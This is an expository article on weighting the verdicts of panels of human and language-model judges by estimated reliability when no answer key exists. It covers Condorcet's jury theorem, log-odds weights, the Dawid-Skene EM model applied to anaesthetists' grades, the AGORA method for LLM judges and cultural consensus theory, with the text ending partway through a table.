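# Weighting judges by reliability when there is no answer key

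## What a reliability weight is, and what it means without an answer key

Reliability weighting combines several judges' verdicts so that the judges more likely to be right have more influence on the result. A judge is any person or AI model that gives a verdict or score on a question, and a panel is a set of judges whose verdicts are combined. The simplest way to combine them is equal weighting, which means a majority vote or a plain average. A reliability weight instead depends on an estimate of how good each judge is. That estimate normally comes from comparing the judge's verdicts with an answer key, which is a set of accepted correct answers. Moral questions have no agreed answer key, so any weights on them have to be based on something else.

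In a standard case from moral philosophy, a runaway trolley is heading toward five workers, and pushing a stranger off a footbridge would stop it. Madur (2026) put this case to five language models in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* Gemini 3 Flash answered with confidence 5 out of 5 that pushing the stranger is permissible, because five lives outweigh one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 each answered with confidence 4 out of 5 that it is not permissible, appealing to the stranger's rights or to the wrong of using a person as a means. Equal weighting gives four to one against pushing. Should Gemini's verdict count for more than each of the others, less, or the same?

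The models split like this on 21 of Madur's 100 scenarios and were unanimous on the other 79. Each of the five stood alone against the other four at least once, as Claude did on a case about inheritance tax and DeepSeek did on one about academic cheating. A lone dissenter always loses under equal weighting, so only unequal weights could change the verdict in those cases. Human judges don't reliably agree on the right answer either. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators read 100 everyday dilemmas, with the consequences written out, and chose the preferable action. Their agreement was between 0.32 and 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the same three people judged what would be best for the individual described, their agreement was 0.92.

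### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theory of weighting grew out of a theorem about equal votes that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of judges vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each judge votes independently and has the same probability p of being right. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right as the panel grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives figures for small panels. With p = 0.6, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time and a majority of seven 71.0%. With p = 0.8, the figures are 89.6% and 96.7%. If p is below one half, the majority is more likely to be wrong as the panel grows.

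The theorem requires that each judge does better than a coin toss (competence) and that one judge's being right makes it no more or less likely that another is (independence). Independence is much harder to meet. Judges who never communicate can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, concepts and methods, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Language models are a strong example. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine of them carried about as much information as two independent judges.

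It is also hard to meet both conditions at once. One can restore independence in theory by looking only at questions where the common causes are the same, but on some of those questions the shared evidence misleads everybody. Each judge is then wrong more often than right, so the competence condition fails. Even a very large panel can then do no better than the evidence and habits of thought its members share.

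### The best weights when accuracy is known

Real judges differ in accuracy. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, asked how a group should vote when its members share the same objectives but differ in their ability to find the right course of action. Shapley and Grofman reached the same answer separately. For independent judges, and two options equally likely beforehand to be correct, the best rule is a weighted majority in which a judge with accuracy p has the weight

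w = log(p / (1 − p)).

A judge with accuracy p votes yes with probability p if yes is the correct answer, and with probability 1 − p if no is correct. A yes vote therefore multiplies the odds in favour of yes by p/(1 − p), and a no vote divides them by the same number. Since the judges are independent once the correct answer is fixed, their factors can be multiplied, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum in which each judge has weight log(p/(1 − p)). The rule adds the weights of the judges who voted yes, subtracts the weights of those who voted no, and answers yes if the total is above zero. This picks the more probable answer for every pattern of votes, so no other rule can be right more often.

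A judge with accuracy 0.9 gets the weight log 9, or 2.20 in natural logarithms, and a judge with accuracy 0.6 gets log 1.5, or 0.41. Five of the weaker judges have a combined weight of 2.03, so it takes six to outvote the stronger one. (Shapley and Grofman give these weights as 0.954 and 0.176 because they use base-10 logarithms. Changing the base multiplies every weight by the same factor.) A judge who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is right less often gets a negative weight, because a yes from that judge is evidence for no.

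With good weights, a weighted vote can be more accurate than both a simple majority and the best single judge. Shapley and Grofman give the example of five judges with accuracies 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Either of the best judges alone is right 90.0% of the time, and a simple majority is right 87.7% of the time. The weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time, because it follows the two strong judges when they agree and otherwise goes with the majority of the three weak ones.

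In other panels, one judge's vote decides every case under the formula. With accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the third judge's weight exceeds the other two combined, so their votes never matter. If the first judge's accuracy were 0.65 instead, simple majority would be the best rule. Under the assumptions about the spread of expertise in *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993), following the single best expert is optimal far more often than simple majority, especially in large panels.

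In the footbridge case, suppose we assign Gemini an invented accuracy of 0.9 and the other four models 0.6 each. Gemini's weight is then 2.20 against a combined 1.62 for the other four, so the panel's verdict becomes that pushing the stranger is permissible, and Gemini decides every other question too. If the 0.9 is right, the weighted panel is correct 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple majority of the same five models. If Gemini's true accuracy is 0.6, the weighted panel is correct 60% of the time and a simple majority 68%. If some bias lowers Gemini's true accuracy to 0.4, the figures are 40% and 61%. The votes and weights look the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires an answer key or a substitute for one.

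Overestimating a judge's reliability also distorts its weight more near the top of the scale. A judge rated at 0.99 has a weight of 4.60, so twelve judges rated at 0.6 would all have to vote against it to overrule it.

Dependence between judges causes a different problem for the formula. Shapley and Grofman imagine three judges. One is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which, and each of the others is very probably right. If all three agree, all three must be wrong, and no assignment of weights can represent that.

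### Consistency, agreement and validity

People call a judge "reliable" for at least three different reasons. Consistency means giving the same verdict when a question is repeated or asked in an equivalent form. Agreement means giving the same verdict as other judges. Validity means measuring what one is supposed to measure, so on a question with a correct answer, a valid judge's verdicts follow that answer. In the weight formula, p stands for the accuracy that goes with validity, but without an answer key we can observe only consistency and agreement.

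A judge can be perfectly consistent and still have no validity. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language models that compare two answers and pick the better one. They point out that a model that always picks the answer in position A would score perfectly on repetition. Two of the tested models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for repeating their verdicts but also showed position bias. When the researchers showed each pair of answers in both orders, the share of wins for position A differed from an unbiased judge's 50% by 19 percentage points for Qwen and 12.5 for Gemini.

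Moral verdicts have the same weakness. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict on all three runs for 96.1% of them. But on a sample of 100 conflicts, it changed 39% of its verdicts when the researchers moved the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where a developer sets up the model. Across the four models in the main study, retelling a story from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts. A consistency figure therefore depends heavily on what the tester holds fixed.

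Even a well-designed check can miss a bias. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten recent models on twenty dilemmas by asking, among other things, whether the model approved of an action and whether it opposed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off, failed badly, mostly because it tended to answer "no" whichever question it was asked. GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no bias on the same test. But when Huang replaced yes and no with neutral labels and varied everything else, Luna showed a strong bias toward the affirmative verdict (0.42, where the maximum is 1). Weighting the two models by the simpler test would have given Luna more weight despite a bias that the test could not detect.

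Agreement has its own traps, one of them arithmetical. Judges who mostly give the same common verdict will often match by luck, and for this reason researchers use chance-corrected measures. On a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, Norman and colleagues' best model matched the human verdict 84.9% of the time but scored only 0.51 after correction. (The raw figure leaves out the pairs that humans called a tie, so luck may not explain the whole gap.)

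The more serious problem is that judges can agree because they are alike. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), a study of the moral principles behind ethical verdicts, found that frontier models resembled one another in the principles they chose more than human annotators did. The overlap between models and humans was much lower, down to 0.235 out of 1 for principles of duty. Weighting judges by agreement would count the models' similarity as evidence of accuracy. The models could be similar because they have all found the better principles, but shared training would produce the same pattern.

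### Three meanings of "no answer key"

What the weight should measure depends on why the key is missing. One possibility is that a correct answer exists but nobody knows it. *13 theorems in search of truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) describes the whole tradition since Condorcet as holding that there is a true ordering of the options by some ideal standard, such as justice or the public interest, and that a good procedure is one likely to find the best option. The weight then keeps its original meaning, and the difficulty is estimating it. Statistical models of this kind assume an unobserved correct answer behind the judges' votes, called a hidden label, and use it to infer each judge's accuracy. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) illustrates the hoped-for result with a made-up panel of five language models. Three favour the wrong answer, but weights fitted on unlabelled questions overturn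 the majority and pick the right one. The fitting relies on Condorcet's demanding condition, here that the language models err independently given the hidden answer.

Alternatively, the group's shared view may itself be the answer. Where there may be no "correct" choice, Shapley and Grofman allow correctness to be defined as what an infinitely large population would choose by majority vote. A judge's weight then measures how well the judge represents that population or knows its opinion. A dissenter with excellent moral arguments rightly gets a low weight, because the question is what the group thinks. The answer therefore depends on which group is chosen. In the statistical model in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), the hidden variable is the preference of the panel whose votes are being analysed, which the paper explicitly distinguishes from correctness. A different panel may therefore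 give a different answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a jury theorem applies only if the correct answer does not depend on who is on the panel or how it votes. The panel's own consensus fails this condition, though the settled opinion of an outside population can meet it.

The last possibility is that there is no correct answer. Then p is undefined, and a weight cannot be an estimate of accuracy. It can still be a share of influence that someone defends on other grounds, such as whom the judge speaks for or who has to live with the result, and equal weighting becomes a claim about fairness. Consistency still matters somewhat, because a model's verdict that changes with the position of the instructions is not a stable attitude that anyone could count. Shapley and Grofman exclude cases where preferences diverge so far that agreement on the criteria is impossible even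 in principle, though they add that many apparent disagreements about ends are really about consequences. Disagreement about the footbridge case can't be explained that way, because the scenario stipulates that pushing results in one death instead of five.

Philosophers disagree about which of these situations applies to moral questions. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On that view, either Gemini or the other four models are mistaken about the footbridge, and it makes as much sense to ask who is more likely to be right as it does when doctors disagree about a diagnosis. But doctors eventually learn how the patient fared, while no comparable outcome shows whether a moral verdict was correct. A realist therefore needs some reason to think that agreement or consistency is evidence of truth, and has to admit that a whole panel, or a whole society,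 could be wrong.

Anti-realists deny that there are such independent truths, but they disagree about what follows. Those who think a moral verdict expresses an attitude will say that Gemini and Claude have different commitments, and that no accuracy figure could rank them. Constructivists, who hold that people make moral standards through agreement or reasoning, can keep the idea of a correct verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a jury theorem can use a standard that a society constructed before the vote. Anti-realists have trouble explaining why one judge should count for more than another. They can point to better knowledge of the facts, to coherence, or to a mandate from the people affected, and each would produce different weights.

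Several kinds of evidence can stand in for an answer key. The pattern of disagreements over many questions can yield an estimate of each judge's error rate. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) applies this approach to language models' moral judgments. Closeness to the group's consensus can show how well a judge knows a shared view. A judge's predictions of what the others will answer can reveal knowledge that the votes alone do not. Judges can also rate one another, and a repeated calculation can then give more weight to ratings from judges who are themselves rated highly, a procedure Shapley and Grofman suggested for experts without a track record. Finally, one can check whether a single judge's verdicts are consistent with one another and whether its reasons support them.

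## Five anaesthetists: estimating error rates from disagreement

Before an operation, an anaesthetist grades how fit the patient is for an anaesthetic. Two anaesthetists can read the same notes and choose different grades, and nobody has a list of the true grades. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates from the doctors' grades alone. Statisticians still use their model and have built many others on it.

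Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) describe the data and refit the model with modern software in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*. Five anaesthetists graded 45 patients from 1 to 4 after reading a standard form about each. The first anaesthetist graded every patient three times, several weeks apart, and the other four graded them once, which makes seven grades per patient and 315 in all. All seven grades were the same for only 16 patients. Even the first anaesthetist, rereading the same forms, graded 13 of the 45 patients inconsistently.

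### A hidden grade and a table of errors

The hidden label in this model is the patient's true grade, and πₖ is the share of patients whose true grade is k. Each anaesthetist j has a table of error probabilities, in which θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that j gives grade l to a patient whose true grade is k. A perfect judge's table would have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The model assumes the anaesthetists err independently once the true grade is fixed.

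The model gives each judge a table of error rates instead of the single accuracy p of Condorcet's theorem, because judges can err in different directions. Pullin and colleagues also fitted the model to five dentists who looked for decay in X-rays of several thousand teeth. The first dentist recognised an estimated 99% of the healthy teeth but only 41% of the decayed ones. For the fifth dentist the figures were 69% and 91%. A report of decay from the first dentist is strong evidence, because this dentist reports decay about forty times as often for a decayed tooth as for a healthy one. The fifth dentist reports it only about three times as often. So in this model, how much a judge's verdict counts depends on which verdict it is. A condemnation from a lenient moral judge, who rarely condemns, could count for more than one from a harsh judge.

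### The EM steps

We don't know the true grades or each doctor's table, but we could fill in the tables by counting if we knew the grades, and work out the probable grades with Bayes' rule if we knew the tables. Expectation–maximization (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between these two calculations.

Let Tᵢ(k) be the current probability that patient i has true grade k. A natural first guess is the share of votes for grade k. Patient 36 received grade 3 four times and grade 4 three times, so T₃₆(3) starts at 4/7 and T₃₆(4) at 3/7.

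The maximization step treats these probabilities as fractional patients and counts. Write nᵢⱼ(l) for the number of times that anaesthetist j gave patient i grade l, and N for the number of patients. Then

θⱼ(k, l) = Σᵢ Tᵢ(k) nᵢⱼ(l) / Σᵢ Σₘ Tᵢ(k) nᵢⱼ(m)

πₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ Tᵢ(k).

The first formula gives the share of doctor j's grades that were l, weighting each patient by Tᵢ(k), the probability that the patient's true grade is k. The second averages that probability over all patients.

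The expectation step then uses the new tables to revise the grades. For each possible grade k, it multiplies πₖ by the probability of every grade the patient received:

Tᵢ(k) ∝ πₖ × Πⱼ Πₗ θⱼ(k, l)^nᵢⱼ(l).

The sign ∝ means the results for the four grades still have to be divided by their sum, so that they add up to 1. Independence permits the multiplication. The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Dawid and Skene call the procedure slow but sure, and no round makes the observed grades less probable under the model.

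Patient 3 shows the expectation step at work. The first anaesthetist gave this patient grades 1, 1 and 2, the third gave a 1, and the second, fourth and fifth each gave a 2. With the tables that Pullin and colleagues estimated, the products for the two plausible grades are

grade 1: 0.37 × 0.86 × 0.86 × 0.10 × 0.17 × 0.88 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.000022

grade 2: 0.41 × 0.06 × 0.06 × 0.85 × 0.58 × 0.10 × 0.73 × 0.65 ≈ 0.000035.

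The first number in each line is the share of patients with that grade. The next three belong to the first anaesthetist and the last four to the others in order. Dividing by the sum gives 39% for grade 1 and 61% for grade 2. Pullin and colleagues report 38% and 62%, because they average over the uncertainty in the tables instead of using one set of values.

### What the doctors' tables look like

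The diagonals of the five tables give each doctor's estimated chance of choosing the true grade.

| Anaesthetist | True grade 1 | True grade 2 | True grade 3 | True grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Third | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fourth | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Fifth | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

Most errors are one grade off. The second anaesthetist, for instance, gives a grade of 3 to an estimated 31% of the patients whose true grade is 2.

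The last column deserves little trust because it mostly reflects the model's starting assumption. Pullin and colleagues used a Bayesian version of the model, which begins roughly as if each doctor had already graded eight imaginary patients of each true grade and got 60% of them right. Only one real patient, number 11, is clearly a 4. A doctor who graded that patient once, and correctly, ends up at about (4.8 + 1)/(8 + 1) = 0.64, which is close to the table's values for all four doctors who graded once.

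Dawid and Skene had no such safeguard. In *Maximum likelihood estimation of reviewers' acumen in central review setting*, Zhao, Boyett and colleagues (2011) object that most of the grade probabilities in the 1979 fit are exactly 0 or 1, which they find very unlikely given how much the doctors disagreed. For patient 36, who received four 3s and three 4s, the 1979 fit gives grade 4 a probability of 1. Zhao and colleagues' variant of the method gives grade 3 a probability of 73%, and the Bayesian fit gives it 78%.

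That certainty comes from a zero in the second anaesthetist's table. The 1979 fit puts three patients in grade 4, the same three to whom the second anaesthetist gave a 4. With those labels, the estimated chance that this doctor calls a true 3 a 4 is zero. Any patient who gets a 4 from this doctor then has zero probability of being a 3, whatever the other doctors think, so the next round of counting produces the same zero and EM can't leave it. In effect, one doctor defined the category, which lowered the other doctors' estimated reliability. The first anaesthetist gave those three patients a 4 only four times in nine, so this doctor's estimated chance of recognising a true 4 is 0.44. From the same 315 grades, the Bayesian fit estimates that chance at 0.69, and Zhao and colleagues estimate it at 0.87.

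Patient 12 shows a different weakness. The first anaesthetist gave this patient a 2 on all three occasions, while the others gave 3, 3, 4 and 3. The Bayesian fit gives grade 2 a probability of 87% because it treats the three 2s as independent evidence, as Dawid and Skene did, although they came from one doctor reading one form. If the first anaesthetist's opinion counted once, the same tables would favour grade 3 by about two to one. Counting repeated ratings separately gives more influence to a judge who makes the same mistake every time. The same problem can arise when someone samples a language model several times on the same dilemma and enters each answer as a separate vote.

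### How agreement can reveal accuracy

A smaller case shows where the information about accuracy comes from. Suppose three judges vote on questions with two possible answers, coded +1 and −1, each of which is correct half the time. Judge j is right with probability pⱼ whichever answer is correct, and the judges err independently. Write z for the correct answer and xⱼ for judge j's vote. The product xⱼz is +1 when the judge is right and −1 when the judge is wrong, so its average is

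aⱼ = pⱼ − (1 − pⱼ) = 2pⱼ − 1.

This is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who tosses a coin. We can't observe it, because we don't know z. But we can observe the product of two judges' votes, and since z² = 1,

x₁x₂ = (x₁z)(x₂z).

With independent errors, the average of the right-hand side is a₁a₂. Call the average of the left-hand side r₁₂. Then r₁₂ = a₁a₂, and likewise r₁₃ = a₁a₃ and r₂₃ = a₂a₃. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third removes a₂ and a₃:

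a₁² = r₁₂r₁₃ / r₂₃.

Say the first and second judges agree on 74% of the questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. An average product is the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement, so r₁₂ = 0.48, r₁₃ = 0.32 and r₂₃ = 0.24. The formula gives a₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so a₁ = 0.8 and the first judge's accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation for the other two gives a₂ = 0.6 and a₃ = 0.4, which are accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7. No answer key was necessary, because the correct answer is the only thing that makes these judges agree more often than chance. (If two of them also share mistakes, they agree more often for that reason too, and the formula credits them with accuracy they don't have.)

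These estimates need to be precise to be useful as weights. The formula log(p/(1 − p)) gives the three judges weights of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85. The two weaker judges have a combined weight of 2.23, just enough to outvote the first, so the best rule for this panel is a simple majority. Estimating the first judge's accuracy at 0.91 instead of 0.90 would raise that judge's weight to 2.31, enough to decide every verdict alone.

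Two judges are not enough, because they supply a single equation, r₁₂ = a₁a₂, for two unknowns. A value of 0.48 fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 in either order, but also 0.98 and 0.75, or about 0.85 for both. More questions would give a more precise estimate of r₁₂ but would not show which pair of accuracies is right. Three judges are also the minimum when each judge has a full table of error rates and the two answers are not equally common. Three yes-or-no judges can produce eight patterns of votes, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers, and the model has seven unknowns: two error rates per judge and the share of questions on which yes is correct. Two judges supply only three numbers for five unknowns.

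### Mostly right or mostly wrong

The three-judge formula gives a₁², so a₁ could be positive or negative. If a₁ = −0.8, a₂ = −0.6 and a₃ = −0.4, the pairwise products are the same as before because the minus signs cancel. These values correspond to accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A panel that is mostly wrong therefore produces the same agreements as one that is mostly right, and asking more questions cannot distinguish them. The full Dawid–Skene model has the same symmetry, since swapping the names of the hidden labels and rearranging the tables to match gives an equally good fit.

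Disagreement shows which judges belong in the same group. If one judge's votes correlate negatively with everyone else's, the panel divides into two groups, and at most one group can be better than chance. The data don't show which one, so choosing between them requires assuming a competent majority, meaning that most of the judges are right more often than wrong.

This assumption is usually easy to miss in a method. In EM it can enter with the first guess. Zhao and colleagues point out that if every patient starts with the same grade probabilities, the counting step finds no relation between a doctor's grades and the true ones, and the estimates never change. Starting from the vote shares avoids this problem by favouring the majority. With two possible labels, starting from the reversed vote shares would lead EM to the mirror-image solution, in which the majority is usually wrong. In the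 Bayesian version, the assumption comes from the imaginary patients, 60% of whom the doctor grades correctly. Pullin and colleagues call this a weakly held belief that raters do better than a coin toss. They note that the user's guide for Stan, the statistical language they use, suggests a prior accuracy of 0.83 when there are two categories.

The starting point also affects whether EM finds the best fit. In *Spectral Methods Meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues note that the function EM maximizes can have several peaks, which makes EM's performance hard to guarantee. They propose a separate first stage to choose a good starting point. This helps EM avoid lower peaks, but the mirror-image solution is a different problem because it fits the data exactly as well as the one we want.

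*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) proves that for independent judges with known accuracies, one who is right 30% of the time is as useful as one who is right 70% of the time, because the best rule reverses the first judge's votes. Without an answer key to measure those accuracies, we need the competent-majority assumption to tell whose votes to reverse.

The competent-majority assumption is modest for anaesthetists, who have trained for the task and whose colleagues have seen what happened to earlier patients. On a moral question, it is itself a moral claim, and sometimes a large one. Suppose four judges in a slaveholding society answer a hundred questions about what an owner may do to a slave. Three mostly follow local custom, and the fourth, an abolitionist, mostly gives the opposite answer. The votes might fit equally well if the three have an accuracy of 0.8 and the abolitionist 0.2,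 or if the three have 0.2 and the abolitionist 0.8. The competent-majority assumption selects the first solution. This gives the abolitionist a weight of −1.39, so whenever the abolitionist answers that an owner may not do something, the answer counts as evidence that the owner may.

Testing a panel on a few questions whose answers nobody seriously doubts, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun, can show that the panel isn't wrong about everything. This doesn't settle the direction on the disputed questions, because a panel could pass and still do no better than chance on them. The slaveholding panel might well pass too.

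The strength of the assumption also depends on what the hidden label stands for. If it is the panel's own shared view, it is almost trivial that most members are right about it more often than not. If it is a moral truth, the assumption is that common opinion, or whatever a set of language models absorbed from common training, leans towards that truth on the questions asked. EM will return an answer even if no correct one exists. The label is the division of the questions that best explains the pattern of votes, whether or not that division matches what is right. If a panel's members differ mainly in how much they care about consequences, the label may separate the cases where acting has good consequences from the rest. "Accuracy" would then measure how closely a judge follows that one principle. Pullin and colleagues attach a similar condition to their aim of estimating the true class "to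 the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined".

### AGORA: language models as judges

*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) applies the same idea to language models that score texts on an ordered scale, such as 1 to 5. Dawid–Skene ignores the order of the grades, so on a five-point scale it has to estimate 20 probabilities per judge, while AGORA needs five numbers. A few hundred texts provide little evidence for each of those 20 probabilities.

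It assumes that each text has a hidden quality θ, which can take any value, and that judge i gives it a score of at least k with probability

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αᵢθ − βᵢₖ))).

The thresholds βᵢₖ describe how the judge uses the scale, so a lenient judge has low ones. The discrimination αᵢ is the judge's reliability, meaning how sharply the scores respond to quality. If the threshold is 0, a judge with a discrimination of 2 puts a good text (θ = 1) above it 88% of the time and a poor one (θ = −1) 12% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.2, the figures are 55% and 45%, and the scores carry almost no information. An EM procedure estimates the hidden qualities and the judges' parameters in turn. A judge's influence on the final score is roughly proportional to αᵢ², multiplied by a factor that is large where the judge's scores separate texts well and small where the judge gives nearly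 every text the same score.

AGORA fits a separate discrimination for each dimension, such as coherence or relevance, because a judge who is good on one can be poor on another. It also estimates how the dimensions are correlated, so coherence scores can help estimate relevance.

The model assumes that discriminations are positive, so no judge's scores can count in reverse. As a safeguard, the program also flips the sign of all the estimated qualities if they correlate negatively with the plain average of the judges' scores. This step again relies on the competent-majority assumption.

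To test the method, Ahn drew 100 random panels of five from a set of ten language models. The panels scored texts from three benchmarks: 1,600 news summaries in SummEval, 360 replies in conversations in Topical-Chat, and 19,725 segments of English-to-German translation in WMT22. All three have human ratings, which Ahn used only to evaluate the results. The table gives the rank correlation with the human ratings for 50 texts and for all of them.

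| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat | WMT22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.518 / 0.543 | 0.715 / 0.703 | 0.441 / 0.434 |
| Average without the highest and lowest scores | 0.536 / 0.558 | 0.718 / 0.705 | 0.439 / 0.438 |
| Average without the least-agreeing judge | 0.538 / 0.562 | 0.719 / 0.710 | 0.452 / 0.437 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 / 0.561 | 0.702 / 0.717 | 0.420 / 0.438 |
| AGORA | 0.545 / 0.568 | 0.728 / 0.729 | 0.450 / 0.439 |

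AGORA beats the plain average in every column, by 0.005 to 0.027. The gains are small but consistent, with AGORA ahead in at least 95% of the panels at each size on every benchmark. For 50 texts, each panel's result is an average over 15 sets of 50, so someone with only one set has a lower chance of coming out ahead than this figure suggests.

Reliability weights account for only part of the improvement. With 50 SummEval texts, modelling each judge's use of the scale raises the correlation from 0.518 to 0.527, adding the discriminations raises it to 0.540, and adding the correlations between dimensions raises it to 0.545. Dropping the judge who agrees least with the others gives 0.538, and on the small WMT22 sets this crude rule does slightly better than AGORA. Using only the judge who agrees most with the others is much riskier, as it scores 0.674 on the small Topical-Chat sets, well below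 the plain average.

The human ratings in the benchmarks show that these language models' scores rise with quality as people see it, a question that moral panels leave open. Ahn warns that any bias all the judges share remains in the combined score.

### When a plain average does better

Dawid–Skene does worse than the plain average on all three benchmarks when it has only 50 texts, but better on all three when it has all the texts. The small sets hold too little evidence to estimate the error rates in its tables.

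The three-judge formula can give bad estimates on small samples because it divides by r₂₃, a small number that we know only roughly. With 50 questions, the standard error of r₂₃ is about 0.14, so we could easily observe 0.15 when the true value is 0.24. Putting 0.15 into the formula gives a₁² = 1.02, which would make the first judge right more than 100% of the time. A slightly higher r₂₃ would give the first judge an accuracy just short of 1 and an enormous weight.

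Ahn works out how many items it takes before estimated weights pay off. Accuracy here means the squared correlation between the combined score and the hidden quality. The plain average falls short of the best possible accuracy by a fixed amount Δ, however many items there are, because it ignores the differences between judges. AGORA falls short by about κ/N on N items, where κ measures the cost of estimating the parameters. Estimated weights therefore win on average once N exceeds

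N_c = κ / Δ.

In the simplified model Ahn uses for this calculation, Δ is zero when all the judges are equally reliable, and no other weighting can beat the plain average. Δ grows with the square of the spread in the judges' reliabilities, so halving the spread quadruples the number of items needed.

Ahn's example has five judges whose scores correlate with the true quality at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The best weights give the strongest judge almost five times the weight of the weakest, but raise accuracy only from 0.744 to 0.793. The estimated weights have an even chance of beating the average at 23 items and a 90% chance at 53, and Ahn's approximate formula gives an N_c of about 27. If the five correlations were four times as close together, from 0.55 to 0.65, N_c would be about 435 and the gain from reaching it would be much smaller. These figures come from a large-sample formula and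 are somewhat optimistic. In 4,000 simulated data sets for the original example, AGORA beat the average 47% of the time at 25 items, compared with 55% under the formula.

The calculation also assumes that the model is correct, including that the judges' errors are independent and that every reliability is positive. If either assumption fails, N_c no longer marks the point where estimated weights become safe, because adding items makes the estimates more precise but doesn't make them correct.

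Economists ran into the same problem long before anyone used language models as judges. When they combine several forecasts of inflation, for example, a plain average often beats weights estimated from each forecaster's past errors, a result known as the forecast combination puzzle. Part of the explanation, which Ahn's calculation makes exact, is that when forecasters are similar in quality, the best weights are nearly equal, and noise in the estimated weights adds more error than equal weighting does. Forecasters eventually see the inflation figure, but a panel without an answer key has to estimate its weights from agreement alone, which is harder and carries the same risk.

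Pullin and colleagues describe a compromise between equal and fully estimated weights. In their hierarchical version of Dawid–Skene, the judges' error tables are variations on a common table, and the data determine how much they vary. If the tables don't vary, all the judges have equal influence, while if they vary widely, each judge's table depends only on that judge's record. They cite earlier simulations and examples in which this version generally predicted better than the original. It protects against extreme weights based on little evidence, but it still needs some information or assumption to establish which way round the labels go.

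Moral panels tend to provide little evidence about which judges are more reliable. A unanimous verdict raises every judge's estimated reliability alike, so any difference between the weights of Madur's five language models would have to come from the 21 scenarios on which they disagreed.

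## Anthropologists' questionnaires: when the group's shared view is the answer

An anthropologist who asks villagers which diseases are contagious wants to know what they believe, whether or not a doctor would agree. The anthropologist doesn't know the village's answers or which informants (the villagers interviewed) are reliable. James Boster, an anthropologist, met this problem when he led Aguaruna informants through gardens and asked them to name each manioc plant. The informants who agreed most with the others also gave the most consistent answers when he asked them again, and he took agreement as a sign of knowledge.

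Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, turned this idea into a mathematical model, the start of cultural consensus theory. Like the Dawid–Skene model, the model infers the hidden labels and each judge's reliability from the judges' answers alone. But the hidden label is the culture's own answer, and an informant's reliability, or cultural competence, is the share of those answers that the informant knows.

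The model assumes that informants draw on the same set of answers, that they answer independently, and that each informant's chance of knowing the answer is the same for every question. In simulations, Romney and colleagues found that uneven difficulty did little harm. The assumption of a single set of answers matters much more.

### From matching answers to competence

Suppose each question has L possible answers. Informant i knows the culture's answer with probability cᵢ and otherwise guesses, choosing each option equally often. Two informants who both know the answer always match, and this happens with probability cᵢcⱼ. In every other case at least one of them is guessing, so they match with probability 1/L. Their overall rate of matching is therefore

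mᵢⱼ = cᵢcⱼ + (1 − cᵢcⱼ)/L,

which rearranges to

cᵢcⱼ = (L mᵢⱼ − 1)/(L − 1).

The right-hand side is the observed match rate corrected for guessing. For true-or-false questions, the three-judge formula comes from these same equations, with cᵢ in place of aᵢ and a different interpretation of what makes an answer correct.

With more than three informants, there are more equations than unknowns, and because of chance variation no set of competences satisfies them all exactly. Romney and colleagues look for the competences that minimize the squared differences between their products and the corrected matches. Statisticians call this extracting a single factor.

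They demonstrate the method on students answering 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions. They had the answer key but didn't use it in the estimation. The table shows four of the students, here called A, B, C and D.

| Pair | Matches out of 40 | Corrected match | Product of fitted competences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 27 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| A and C | 25 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| A and D | 22 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
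| B and C | 34 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| B and D | 21 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| C and D | 23 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

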